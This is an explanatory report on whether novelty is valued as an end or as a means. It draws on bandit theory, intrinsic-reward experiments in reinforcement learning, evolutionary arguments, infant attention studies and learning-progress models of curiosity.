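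The exploring comes in bursts, however, each lasting about ten rounds after a change and followed by a long stretch of repetition. An agent with many separate interests would look steadier. If it has twenty, such as food, music and work, and each changes independently with h = 0.01, it will be trying something new in at least one of them in 88% of rounds. An observer could easily mistake this for wanting novelty for its own sake.

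### Going back to look again

The agent in that example can't miss a change, because its favourite changes along with everything else. In life, an option that somebody gave up long ago may improve without any sign. In 1988 Peter Whittle introduced the name "restless bandit" for this kind of problem, in which options keep changing while the agent isn't using them. The broader term "non-stationary bandit" covers any bandit problem whose payoffs shift over time. The guarantee for Gittins's rule doesn't hold for restless bandits, because it requires unused options to stay the same.

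A diner with two restaurants can illustrate the problem. The first always serves a dinner worth 6. The second has two chefs, who take turns: one cooks dinners worth 10 and the other cooks dinners worth 0. After each evening there is a 1% chance that they swap. If the diner has just had a bad dinner there, the chance that the good chef will be cooking n evenings later is

(1 − 0.98ⁿ)/2.

The chance of a good dinner at the other restaurant is 1% on the evening after a bad one, 9% after ten evenings and 43% after a hundred. Waiting makes a visit more likely to succeed, but waiting too long means missing good dinners. Her average is highest if she eats at the reliable restaurant for seventeen evenings and tries the other on the eighteenth. She then keeps going back until she gets a bad dinner, after which she waits another seventeen evenings. Her dinners are worth 7.65 on average under this plan,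 compared with 6 if she never returned and 8 if she always knew who was cooking.

The diner explores regularly and with no end date. This counts as novelty, since she can't know who is cooking without going to find out. But that one fact is all she learns, which is far less than a beginner learns from a Rubik's Cube. An agent that explores only as a means will seek whatever information is useful, which may mean checking the same few things for ever. Yudkowsky could accept this example and still say that the diner lacks the kind of boredom he was praising.

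When payoffs are noisy as well as changeable, the agent's task is harder because a bad result may be due to chance. In 2014 Omar Besbes, Yonatan Gur and Assaf Zeevi worked out how much an agent should explore in such cases, given the rate of change. They let payoffs drift or jump without warning and limited only the total amount of change over the agent's life. They proved that in the worst case even the best rule does less well than an all-knowing agent, and that the loss per round grows in proportion to the cube root of the average change per round. A fairly simple rule comes close to this minimum loss. The agent discards its evidence at regular intervals and starts again, and within each interval it makes a set share of its choices at random. That share also grows with the cube root of the rate of change, so if change becomes a thousand times slower, the agent should make a tenth as many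 random choices. In the earlier example, where the agent noticed every change, the same slowdown would have cut exploration by a factor of about 32. Exploration falls less here because the agent can't tell when the world has changed and so has to keep checking.

### A fixed bonus for novelty

Restless bandit problems soon become too hard to solve exactly as the number of options grows. An agent with limited computing power may therefore do better with a rule of thumb. One of the simplest is to add a fixed bonus to the expected reward of any new option.

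In the changing world with h = 0.01, an untried option pays 0.5 on average, and the ideal agent tries new options until it finds one that pays at least 0.909. An agent that adds a fixed bonus of 0.409 to the value of every untried option, then picks the highest total, makes exactly the same choices without calculating the value of information. A fixed bonus works here because the agent's future always looks equally long. In the fixed world, the right bonus shrinks as the rounds run out, from 0.469 with a thousand left to 0.268 with ten left and zero in the last round.

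The bonus doesn't need to be exactly right, either. A bonus of 0.409 earns 2.6% less than the ideal policy if changes come four times as often as the agent's designer expected, and 1% less if they come a quarter as often. An agent that calculates carefully from a false belief can lose more. A diner who is convinced that restaurants never change will reason correctly that there is no point in going back after a bad dinner, and will average 6 instead of 7.65.

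Simulations suggest that built-in rewards for exploring can work well in more complicated surroundings. In *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues tested artificial agents in networks of linked places, most of them with 100 places arranged in corridors and rooms. The agents began without a map, and each pursued one of six built-in rewards. One reward was for reaching places the agent had rarely visited. The authors call this novelty, although the agent may have nothing left to learn there. Another was for information gain, measured by how much each move changed the agent's map. This is closer to novelty as this report defines it.

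Agents seeking information gain were generally the best at discovering every place and building an accurate map, while agents seeking rarely visited places were the best at spreading their visits evenly. Gruaz and colleagues included evenness because the world changes, and an agent that explores everything once and then stays in a corner will miss whatever turns up elsewhere. They show that visiting all places equally often is the same as keeping the expected time between visits as short as possible. They then tested agents with an equal mixture of the two rewards in 135 classes of environment. These agents came close to the best performance on all three measures and were also very good at collecting outside rewards.

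The type of bonus still matters. Agents rewarded for going to rarely visited places fell from among the best at discovery to among the worst where paths branched a lot, because they could miss a parallel branch. Agents rewarded for surprise tended to linger in rooms where their actions had partly random results, since random events stay surprising even after there is nothing more to learn from them.

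### Learning as a separate goal

Peterson and Verstynen (2022) go further in their preprint, *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, and propose that exploring shouldn't aim at reward at all. They point out that exploration and exploitation form a dilemma only when both serve the same goal. A bee that visits an unfamiliar flower in the hope of more pollen has to weigh an uncertain gain against a known one. They would instead give the bee two equally important goals, collecting pollen and learning.

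They measure the value of an observation, E, by how much it changes the agent's memory. It is never negative, and it falls below a set level if the agent keeps observing the same thing. The agent compares its latest reward R with its latest information value:

- if R ≥ E − η, it pursues reward;
- otherwise, it explores.

The number η is a boredom threshold. Raising it makes the agent give up on small amounts of learning sooner.

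Peterson and Verstynen compared this rule with seven others in simulated bandit problems. In one, the best of 121 options, which had given a reward 80% of the time, suddenly became the worst, at 20%. Their agent matched or beat the others overall, though its advantage was usually small. It did much better than the rest when the best option looked poor for the first twenty trials, and also when the experimenters chose the settings of every rule at random. These results support the case for bonuses by showing that an agent can explore purely to learn and still collect as much reward as agents that explore for reward.

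The proposal is less convincing as a solution to the original problem. An earlier version, *A way around the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (2019), claimed that the method finds maximum value with no regret. Lai and Robbins's theorem shows that no method can do that for every set of noisy payoffs. The later version concedes that the proposal replaces one problem with another. An agent that cares only about pollen still needs to know how much pollen to give up for a given amount of learning, and calling the two goals equally important doesn't determine that amount. The rule also depends on units. If the bee measures pollen in milligrams instead of grams, R becomes a thousand times larger while E stays the same, and the bee may stop exploring.

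The boredom threshold is meant to correct for such things, but Peterson and Verstynen say they can't yet derive the right threshold for a given environment. Their test of a changing world is also easy in one important respect, because the option that changes is the one the agent has learned to prefer, so bad results alert it. The diner with two restaurants has the harder task of discovering that a place she has stopped visiting has improved.

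Their agent also values learning when a purely instrumental agent would not. Because E is never negative, their agent puts some value on learning fictions and falsehoods. Peterson and Verstynen accept this consequence and remark that people do seek out such things. Their proposal is therefore best read as a description of an agent that values learning for its own sake, with some evidence that such an agent needn't do any worse as a result.

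### Tiring of familiar things

People may also vary what they do because of satiation, in which a good temporarily loses appeal after someone has just had it. This may be why the man with ten familiar dishes rotates among them.

Suppose he can choose between only two dishes. One is worth 8 points to him and the other 7, but either is worth 3 points less if he ate it the evening before. If he always eats the better dish, he gets 5 points an evening after the first. If he alternates, he averages 7.5, so he will alternate for the rest of his life, even if he has no interest in a third dish.

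Competing needs can have the same effect. One commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* described boredom as complaints from different parts of the mind whose goals the current activity hasn't recently served. On this view, boredom makes people divide their time among several goals. Someone who leaves her desk to see friends and then goes home to sleep has had a varied day, but she may not have done anything new.

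Satiation can also push someone towards an unfamiliar option. The visitor on her last evening in town rates Thai dinners at 7 and expects 5.8 from the Georgian restaurant. If she had Thai food last night and is slightly tired of it, tonight's Thai dinner may be worth only 5. She will then choose the Georgian restaurant even if she has no taste for novelty. Her choice on the last evening is a test of that taste only if she has had a long enough break from Thai food.

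### What choices can reveal

The table shows what four kinds of agent would choose on such a last evening. The options are a good familiar dinner and an unfamiliar one that the agent expects to be slightly worse.

| Agent | If it had the familiar dinner yesterday | If it has had a long break from it |
|---|---|---|
| Explores only as a means, calculates correctly and never tires of anything | Familiar | Familiar |
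| Tires of what it has just had, with no interest in novelty | Unfamiliar | Familiar |
| Adds a fixed bonus to anything new, as a rule of thumb | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |
| Wants novelty as an end | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar |

Any of the four agents might keep exploring, so an observer who sees someone try new things year after year would have to know how fast that person's world changes before concluding anything about their motives. Someone who still picks the unfamiliar dinner on the last evening, after a long break from the familiar one, is neither of the first two agents.

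The third and fourth agents are harder to tell apart, because a dinner can get the same points under a rule of thumb as under a desire. We might distinguish them by offering to replace the bonus with a perfect calculation of what exploring is worth. An agent that uses the bonus only to get better dinners should accept, since its dinners would improve. An agent that wants novelty as an end has a reason to refuse, because it would give up new things that are useless for finding better dinners. This test works only if the agent understands the offer and knows what it wants, which is true of few animals and perhaps not of all people.

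An agent's choices depend on what it expects as well as what it values, and an observer sees neither. If the visitor thinks she is more than 75% likely to come back for another month, she gains by trying the Georgian restaurant tonight instead of on her return, even if she cares only about good dinners. An observer would have to know that she believes this evening is her last to conclude that she wants novelty for its own sake.

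## How could evolution turn a means of exploring into an end?

Someone who gives every unfamiliar restaurant a few extra points will sometimes eat a worse dinner and gain nothing from it later. Yudkowsky claims that people evolved to give novelty something like these extra points because exploring helped their ancestors. But if exploring mattered only because it helped them survive and have children, one might expect natural selection to have produced people who wanted only to have descendants and explored whenever that would help.

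### Why people don't simply want descendants

Yudkowsky explained why this didn't happen in two essays from November 2007. The first, *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, takes its title from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who thought it better to see organisms as carrying out adaptations than as maximizing fitness, or reproductive success. Yudkowsky uses taste as an example. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a liking for them led people to the food they most needed. Rich countries now have too many calories, but the liking remains, and ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything people ate then. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious.

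Natural selection can't adjust a taste to each person's situation, so a taste spreads if the people who have it leave more descendants overall, even if it doesn't help them every time.

A taste for novelty can be crude and still useful, as the visitor choosing between Thai and Georgian dinners can illustrate. Suppose her ancestors compared only tonight's dinners, and each came across one unfamiliar restaurant during a thirty-evening stay. Trying it lowers tonight's score by 1.2 points and adds 0.4 points on average to every later evening, so it is worthwhile if more than three evenings remain after tonight. A diner who compares only tonight's dinners never tries it, unless she has a built-in taste that adds 2 points to her enjoyment of unfamiliar food, in which case she always does. If the restaurant is equally likely to turn up on any of the thirty evenings, always trying it gains 4.6 points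 on average, compared with 4.68 for a diner who calculated perfectly.

The taste leads to worse choices on the last three evenings, but correcting this would gain only 0.08 points. Selection would therefore strongly favour having the taste over not having it, but would hardly favour replacing it with a perfect calculation, even if the larger brain this required had no drawbacks. The descendants would still want unfamiliar food on their last evenings.

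The second essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, takes its title from a Vernor Vinge novel in which a dying god leaves fragments of its purposes in a human mind. Yudkowsky pointed out that people before the twentieth century had no explicit idea of genetic fitness, so they could not have aimed at it. Selection had one criterion, fitness, but it left people with many separate desires, and he counted a taste for novelty among them.

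Desires of this kind leave a lot for the individual to work out. Astral Codex Ten's *Willpower, Human and Machine* gives the example of eating a slice of Swiss cheese from the fridge. Evolution produced the hunger, and the writer learned for himself that opening the fridge would satisfy it.

### Do animals learn to explore?

Selection might have built in only a few basic desires, such as hunger and the desire to avoid pain. Animals could then have learned to like exploring because it often led to food. In that case, they would seek novelty as a learned means of getting food, and the claim that evolution made novelty an end would be wrong.

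In the 1940s, the American psychologist Clark Hull thought that all motivation came from bodily needs, as Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) recount in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In his theory, hunger drives an animal to act, and relief from hunger reinforces the action that brought it. If a sound regularly comes just before food, the sound becomes rewarding too. Psychologists call this secondary reinforcement, and Hull used it to explain every motive that didn't come directly from a bodily need.

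Experiments with monkeys and rats provided evidence against the theory. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without an outside reward, and he proposed that they had a separate drive to manipulate things. Other researchers found that monkeys would press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Under some conditions hungry rats explored unfamiliar places instead of eating, and rats would cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Experimenters could also teach animals other things by rewarding them with a chance to explore.

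Hull's defenders could reply that these animals had learned to expect food or safety from exploring. There are two main reasons to doubt this. Babies start exploring soon after birth, before they have had much chance to connect it with being fed. A learned reward also loses its power unless the original reward keeps following it, so a rat eventually loses interest in a sound that is no longer followed by food. Exploring keeps its appeal even when neither food nor safety follows. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne concluded in 1966 that exploratory behaviour was unlikely to derive from hunger, thirst, sex, pain or fear. Barto, Singh and Lewis also judge, in their later paper *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, that most of the evidence favours a built-in motive.

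This evidence counts heavily against Hull, but an inborn motive to explore could still be a means. An animal might be born believing that unfamiliar places tend to contain good things, and explore them for the sake of those things. The persistence of exploring is some evidence against this, since an animal that kept finding nothing should gradually lose that belief, while a liking for the unfamiliar wouldn't depend on what the animal found.

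### Which rewards would selection favour?

Singh and Barto, who are computer scientists, and Lewis, a psychologist, wanted to know why evolution would make exploring rewarding in itself. They used reinforcement learning, in which an artificial agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it more reward. A designer normally decides what the reward is. With Jonathan Sorg, they instead asked which built-in reward would lead a learning agent to the greatest reproductive success:

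r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all available reward functions r.

Here h is the complete life history of an agent that learns from the reward function r in an environment drawn at random from those its kind might be born into. F(h) is the agent's fitness over that life, and E is the average over environments and luck. "Arg max" means "the r that makes this average largest".

The formula describes one search inside another. Over many generations, selection favors better reward functions, which can reflect only what most environments have in common. During its life, each agent learns what is specific to its surroundings, such as where the food is.

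One candidate for r is a reward for fitness itself, such as one point for every child born. The best reward function can't do worse than this one, since this one is among the options. If an agent rewarded only for fitness already chose the actions with the highest expected fitness, no other reward could do better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, therefore conjecture that a separate reward helps only bounded agents.

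The economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion about people. An agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted as many descendants as possible. An agent without that full understanding may leave more descendants if it also wants food and sex.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) tested the idea in a simulation. An agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after a drink it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Of the 3,240 reward functions tested, every one that outperformed the best food-only function also penalized thirst. If the penalty was too large, the agent spent so much time drinking that it ate too little. Drinking contributed to fitness only by allowing the agent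 to eat, but the best reward function made relief from thirst rewarding in itself.

### The two boxes

Their other experiment comes closer to curiosity. The agent lived in a six-by-six grid, divided into four equal rooms by walls with gaps. Two boxes stood in different outer corners of the grid. Their positions stayed fixed during the agent's life but varied between lives. The agent could open a box, eat, or try to move north, south, east or west, though moves sometimes failed.

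A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, then opened fully, and the food escaped. The agent therefore had to find a closed box, open it and eat on the next step. An open box had a 10% chance of closing at each step. Each meal added 1 to the agent's fitness and satisfied its hunger for one step.

For every situation s and action a, the agent kept an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward that action would eventually lead to. Usually it chose the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally it acted at random. After each step it revised the estimate:

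new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + 0.99 × the highest Q in the next situation],

where r is the reward it had just received and α sets how quickly it learns. All the estimates began very close to zero.

The experimenters searched through 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location. They averaged the results over 200 randomly sampled environments. In the constant condition, the agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes contained food throughout. In the step condition, they lived for 20,000 steps and there was no food for the first half. The table shows the best reward function in each condition.

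| The agent's situation | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Just fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Just fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

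In both conditions, a hungry agent received a higher reward when a box was half-open than when none was. In the constant condition, opening a box brought a positive reward even before the agent ate. In the step condition, it only reduced the penalty for hunger by 0.04 points, but that was enough to make the agent open empty boxes for 10,000 steps.

This apparently pointless activity helped once the food arrived, because the agent had already learned where the boxes were and how to open them. It then ate at a nearly constant rate. Agents rewarded only for eating started slowly because they still had to discover that the boxes contained food. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, whereas agents with the best reward function ran back and forth and ate from both. Agents with some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time but often didn't eat.

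The step condition shows how selection could produce a motive that operates long before it is useful, much as childhood play does. It doesn't show that selection would produce a taste for novelty, because the agent's thousandth half-open box was exactly as rewarding as its first. In that respect, the agent is more like Egan's table-leg carver than someone who gets bored. The search couldn't have found a reward for novelty, because none of the reward functions depended on what the agent had already done.

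The best reward based only on eating also encouraged exploration, though less obviously. It gave the agent a small penalty, 0.005 or 0.01 points, at each hungry step. The estimated value of an action that had led to no food therefore fell below zero, while the estimates for untried actions stayed close to zero, so the agent worked its way through the untried actions. When the reward for a hungry step was exactly zero, this didn't happen and the agent did much worse.

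An agent with optimistic starting estimates is the simulated version of an animal born overrating unfamiliar places. Its optimism serves as a means of exploring, but fades as experience replaces those estimates. A built-in reward for opening boxes lasts for the agent's whole life. Singh and colleagues think this permanence matters in changing environments, where a temporary encouragement to handle the boxes may fade before they contain any food.

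### Rewards for neglected actions

Another experiment did include a reward that depended on the agent's past. A simulated bird searched for worms in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird could see the worm only when standing on it, and it planned as if its current observation contained everything relevant. So it didn't consider which corridors it had just found empty, and expected worms wherever it had eaten them before.

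The bird could receive a reward for eating and another for doing something it hadn't done lately. If it had last taken the same action in the same place c steps ago, the second reward was

1 − 1/c.

This reward is zero for an action the bird last took one step ago, 0.9 after ten steps and 0.99 after a hundred. The best combination gave this reward a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147. With these weights, the bird ate about 409 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61, and one rewarded only for eating usually got stuck and averaged about one.

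The neglected-action reward made the bird go systematically from corridor to corridor for its whole life. Sorg and colleagues ran the same task with another bird that remembered where it had looked since its last meal and used this memory to plan. This bird ate about 115 worms per thousand steps, compared with 75 for the bird with the neglected-action reward, so the reward was a fairly good substitute for memory.

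They also gave the bird a clear view of the worm and varied how far ahead it could plan. It had to plan up to eight steps ahead to reach a worm from anywhere in the grid. When it could plan only some of those steps, the neglected-action reward helped, sometimes as much as planning two more steps would have. The reward didn't help once the bird could plan all eight steps. It also didn't help a bird that couldn't plan at all, because that bird acted at random and ignored every reward.

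These results are the best support in this line of work for Yudkowsky's account, in which selection produces a preference that isn't the most efficient way to explore. But a reward for neglected actions isn't quite a reward for novelty, because it recovers with time whether or not there is anything left to learn. An agent with this reward resembles the man who rotates among ten familiar dishes at least as much as someone who wants to discover an eleventh. The researchers also designed the reward themselves, so the search found how much weight to give it but didn't show that selection would have come up with it.

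In a third world, the best reward discouraged some kinds of exploring. This world contained a dark room two squares wide, and the bird couldn't tell the two squares apart. When the experimenters rewarded the bird only for eating, it kept going in and coming out on the same side, expecting to emerge eventually on the other. This time the search could combine a reward for eating, a reward for actions the bird had rarely tried, and a reward or penalty for places it kept predicting badly. The best combination gave rarely tried actions a small positive weight of 0.047 and badly predicted places a large negative weight of −0.963. With this combination, the bird took the long way around and ate about 90 worms per thousand steps instead of 14.

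A creature that can't make sense of a place may do better to avoid it than to be fascinated by it, but it also needs some encouragement to try things at all. This is one reason to expect evolved creatures to prefer moderate novelty.

### Breeding reward functions

Unlike natural selection, all these experiments searched through ranges of rewards that the researchers had set in advance. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) used genetic programming, which breeds computer programs over many generations and keeps the more successful ones. Each program was a reward function for the agent that needed food and water. The evolved programs did better than the best reward function from the earlier search, and giving them the agent's position improved them slightly. Adding meaningless random inputs hardly slowed their evolution. Variation and selection can therefore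 find useful rewards among many irrelevant possibilities, but these rewards concerned hunger and thirst.

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026) used four evolutionary algorithms to set the rewards for agents learning to solve simple puzzles with keys and doors. The agents always received a reward for finishing. They could also be rewarded for novelty (reaching a situation they had rarely been in), for any action that changed something, and for being near the goal. The algorithms adjusted how much weight each of these had at different stages of training. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba judged the results only by how well the trained agents solved the puzzle.

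Every schedule the algorithms settled on gave novelty the most weight at the start. On one puzzle, all four produced agents that scored higher on average than agents rewarded only for finishing (0.672 to 0.744, against 0.668). On the second puzzle, one scored slightly higher (0.902 against 0.871), but the other three did worse, and two of those usually failed completely.

This evidence for an evolved taste for novelty is weaker than it looks. Each average came from ten training runs whose scores varied a lot, and the study didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant. On the second puzzle, the search never improved on its initial batch of schedules, and the four algorithms ended up with only two different schedules between them. The novelty reward also shrank by design as situations became familiar. We would expect an early emphasis on it if novelty were useful for exploring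 and then stopped mattering.

### When is curiosity worth having?

Nature doesn't define a reward function for living things, as Belikov (2026) notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, so evolution must have produced their preferences. The conditions for useful curiosity in the comment under Soares's post, such as a memory and a long enough life, may also explain why some animals are more curious than others. The commenter thinks that plant-eating animals are not very curious, and that the young are more curious than the old because they have longer to benefit.

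The comment adds the condition that each animal has to learn for itself. A kitten pounces clumsily on imaginary prey because it can't inherit its mother's hunting skill. There isn't room in the genes for everything she learned, and she can't copy her brain into her kitten. An adult that hunted as badly as a kitten would starve, so the kitten practises while it is young. The commenter compares it with an imaginary robot cat, which wouldn't need to play. Its makers could copy a fully trained network into each new body, and the network would need only seconds or minutes to adjust.

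On this account, humans are curious partly because they can inherit so little of their parents' experience. Language helps, but the commenter considers it a very crude way to transfer knowledge.

These conditions are plausible but hard to test without specifying how long a life or how good a memory is enough. In an experiment that Belikov describes, bumblebees rolled small balls without any outside reward, although a worker bee lives only a few weeks. Even a short life may be long enough if learning brings benefits within days.

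Even if people do tolerate repetition better as they age, they may not be treating novelty as a means. Selection could have made the desire for novelty itself weaken with age, as it has with the desire to play. An old person who was still curious could then want new things for their own sake, as a child does, but less strongly.

### Misers and sailors

A means can also become an end within a person's lifetime. John Stuart Mill described this in *Utilitarianism* (1861), using money as his example. Money is worth only what it will buy, but people who have long associated it with the things they want may come to want it for itself. Some would rather keep it than spend it. Mill thought power, fame and virtue could become ends in the same way.

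In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport named this process functional autonomy. A sailor who first went to sea to earn a living may long for it after he has retired with enough money, and a craftsman may keep working carefully when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on it. Allport compared such motives to a tree that grew from a seed but is no longer nourished by it.

Some desires for novelty may have started as a means to something else. A student who reads unfamiliar books to pass her exams may, ten years later, read them for their own sake. Hanson's car buyers might at first want new models to impress the neighbours, and later want them even if nobody else would see them.

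Allport's theory conflicts with the finding that learned rewards lose their power when the original reward stops. He needed to explain why the sailor's longing survives when a rat's interest in a sound does not. The sailor may have found other things to enjoy at sea, such as skill or companionship, and want to go back for those. His longing would then have a new purpose. Habit could also explain it, since people often keep doing things they no longer particularly want to do.

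We can partly tell the two origins apart by when the desire appears and in whom. A desire that selection built in should show up early in life and in people with very different histories, including those whose exploring has brought little reward. A desire that began as a means should be strongest in people whose exploring brought them money, praise or success. Babies' behaviour suggests that a basic interest in new things is inborn. An adult's enthusiasm for foreign restaurants could have either origin, or both.

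### From a reward to a goal

In evolutionary terms, novelty started as a means, like other rewards. Even sex is a means, since it only makes descendants more likely. Singh and colleagues conclude that there is no sharp boundary between rewards for things like play and rewards for things like food.

But a built-in reward for novelty isn't enough to make novelty an end in the way it can be for a person. In these models a reward is a number that changes what an agent does later. The agent with the two boxes had a table of estimates and a rule for updating it. It would open an empty box on the last step of its life, so it passes the behavioural test for wanting open boxes for their own sake. Yet nothing in the table represents the thought that open boxes are worth having, and the agent couldn't consider whether to keep wanting them.

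People can judge whether something is worth having, and their judgment sometimes differs from what they find rewarding. Someone may lie awake clicking on one new thing after another and wish she could stop. Novelty clearly rewards her, but she doesn't think the next headline is worth having. Another person may care about understanding physics and still find most of the work tedious. What people come to value also depends on how they interpret the things that reward them. Two children born with the same pleasure in discovery might grow up to value different things, such as travel and mathematics, and neither may value novelty for its own sake.

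A reader of *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* used his fear of death to illustrate the difference between evolution's "purpose" and his own goals. He accepted that he has this fear because it helped his ancestors reproduce, but said that knowing this didn't change what he wanted. He wouldn't be content to die even if he had a million children. He could be persuaded to accept death if it would achieve something he cared about, although he would still prefer to live.

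We can ask the same two questions about someone who likes new things. She might learn that her curiosity evolved because it helped her ancestors find food. If she is still interested in new things after learning this, she doesn't want novelty for the sake of food or descendants. She might also learn that some unfamiliar subject will never help her with anything else she cares about. If she still wants to study it, and on reflection is glad that she wants to, then novelty has become one of her own ends, regardless of what it was for her ancestors.

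## Why do people prefer a moderate amount of novelty?

Someone who likes studying unfamiliar subjects for their own sake won't like all of them. She may give up on a textbook in a language she can't read as quickly as she would on a textbook she knows by heart. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in infants, children and adults, who often prefer moderate novelty to what is wholly familiar or incomprehensible.

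Preferring a moderate amount of novelty is different from preferring Yudkowsky's mid-level novelty, which is novelty in activities and experiences rather than in breathing or in the way a person reasons. A chess player who tries a variation on her usual opening gets a moderate amount of mid-level novelty, and if she takes up the oboe, she gets a great deal of it. A logician who adopts one new rule of inference gets a moderate amount at the high level, where Yudkowsky saw no need for change. Someone could want moderate novelty at every level, or as much as possible but only in her activities. So an experiment in which people choose puzzles of medium difficulty is no evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about levels.

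### Berlyne's curve

Daniel Berlyne, who rejected Hull's view that exploring derives from bodily needs, gave the best-known account of the preference for moderate novelty in 1960. As something becomes more novel or complex, people like it more up to a point and then less, so a graph of their liking looks like an upside-down U. He later attributed this shape to two opposing systems in the brain. One makes stimulation pleasant, while the other makes it unpleasant but takes stronger stimulation to activate, so a very strange pattern causes more discomfort than pleasure.

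According to *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015), Berlyne measured novelty by how often and how recently someone has encountered a thing, and how closely it resembles other things she has encountered. None of these measures how much she can still learn from it. A page of random letters would count as very novel to someone who had never seen one, although she could learn nothing from it.

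Psychologists can also easily fit an upside-down U to results after the fact. If children prefer the busier of two pictures, a psychologist can place both on the rising side of the curve, and if they prefer the plainer one, on the falling side. Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, pointed out that earlier researchers had mostly judged complexity by eye or inferred it from the very preferences they wanted to explain. They set out to measure complexity independently.

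### Infants watching boxes

In their first experiment, 42 infants aged seven and eight months sat on a parent's lap and watched animations of a box that opened every two seconds. The box always held a toy the first time. After that, each animation had a fixed chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, of showing the toy again when the box opened. The animation ended when the infant looked away for a full second.

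Kidd and her colleagues calculated how surprising each opening would be to an ideal learner that had seen the same sequence. If the learner gave an event the probability P, the event carried

−log₂ P

bits of information. The learner starts out as if it had already seen one toy and one empty box. After ten toys in a row, it gives an eleventh a probability of 11/12, so another toy carries only 0.13 bits, while an empty box carries 3.6.

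Infants were least likely to look away from events that carried about 1.25 bits of information, which an ideal learner would have given a 42% chance. They looked away more often from events that were much more or much less predictable. But the effect was small and barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Infants were about 5% more likely to look away for each increase of one standard deviation in the squared difference between an event's complexity and the average.

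The second experiment gave stronger results. Thirty infants watched three boxes, each with its own toy that popped out from time to time. The corresponding increase was 31%, or 43% if the ideal learner also tracked which toy tended to follow which. However, neither analysis accounted for differences between individual infants.

These infants may have liked moderate surprise rather than learning. Suppose a box contains a toy 42% of the time, at random. By the thirtieth opening, an infant has little left to learn about the box, but each toy still carries about 1.25 bits of surprise. An infant attracted by moderate surprise should keep watching, while one attracted by learning should lose interest. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

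### The noisy television

Engineers have had to separate surprise from learning, because a machine rewarded for surprise rather than learning can get stuck. One simple way to make a machine explore is to have it predict what will happen next and give it more reward the larger its prediction error. This draws it towards things it predicts badly, and the reward fades as its predictions improve.

But random events never become predictable, so the surprise-seeking agents in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations lingered among them. Such an agent may also never leave a television showing static, which researchers call the noisy-television problem. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a virtual maze and let an agent rewarded for prediction error change the channel. The agent took far longer to learn its way to the goal than it did without the television.

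In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a machine for improvement in its predictions instead. The roboticist Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues later suggested that human and animal curiosity works in roughly this way, which they called the learning progress hypothesis. Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, describes a robot that follows these steps:

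1. It predicts the result of an action, acts, and records how wrong it was.
2. It keeps a separate record of errors for each kind of activity.
3. For each activity, it calculates its learning progress, which is its earlier average error minus its recent average error.
4. It usually chooses the activity with the most learning progress, but sometimes tries another in case that one has become more rewarding.

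Suppose a machine has three panels that light up red or green. It makes 100 guesses per session about which colour will come next. One panel alternates, and the machine has already mastered it. Another follows a complicated pattern, and each session of practice halves the machine's errors. The third is random. The table shows the average number of errors the machine would make on each panel.

| | Alternating panel | Patterned panel | Random panel |
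|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in session 1 | 0 | 48 | 50 |
| Errors in session 2 | 0 | 24 | 50 |
| Errors in session 3 | 0 | 12 | 50 |
| Errors in session 4 | 0 | 6 | 50 |
| Progress from session 1 to 2 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Progress from session 3 to 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A machine rewarded for error earns the most on the random panel, so it stays there. A machine rewarded for progress earns nothing on either the alternating panel or the random one, so it practises on the patterned one. Its reward there falls from 24 to 12, then 6, then 3, and soon it would earn more on a harder panel that it could still learn. It therefore behaves as if it prefers moderate difficulty, although nobody programmed that preference.

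Chance makes progress harder to measure. On the random panel, errors would fall by six or more from one session to the next about one time in five. A drop that large looks as good as the real progress on the patterned panel between sessions 3 and 4, so a machine that relies on short records will sometimes return to the random panel by mistake.

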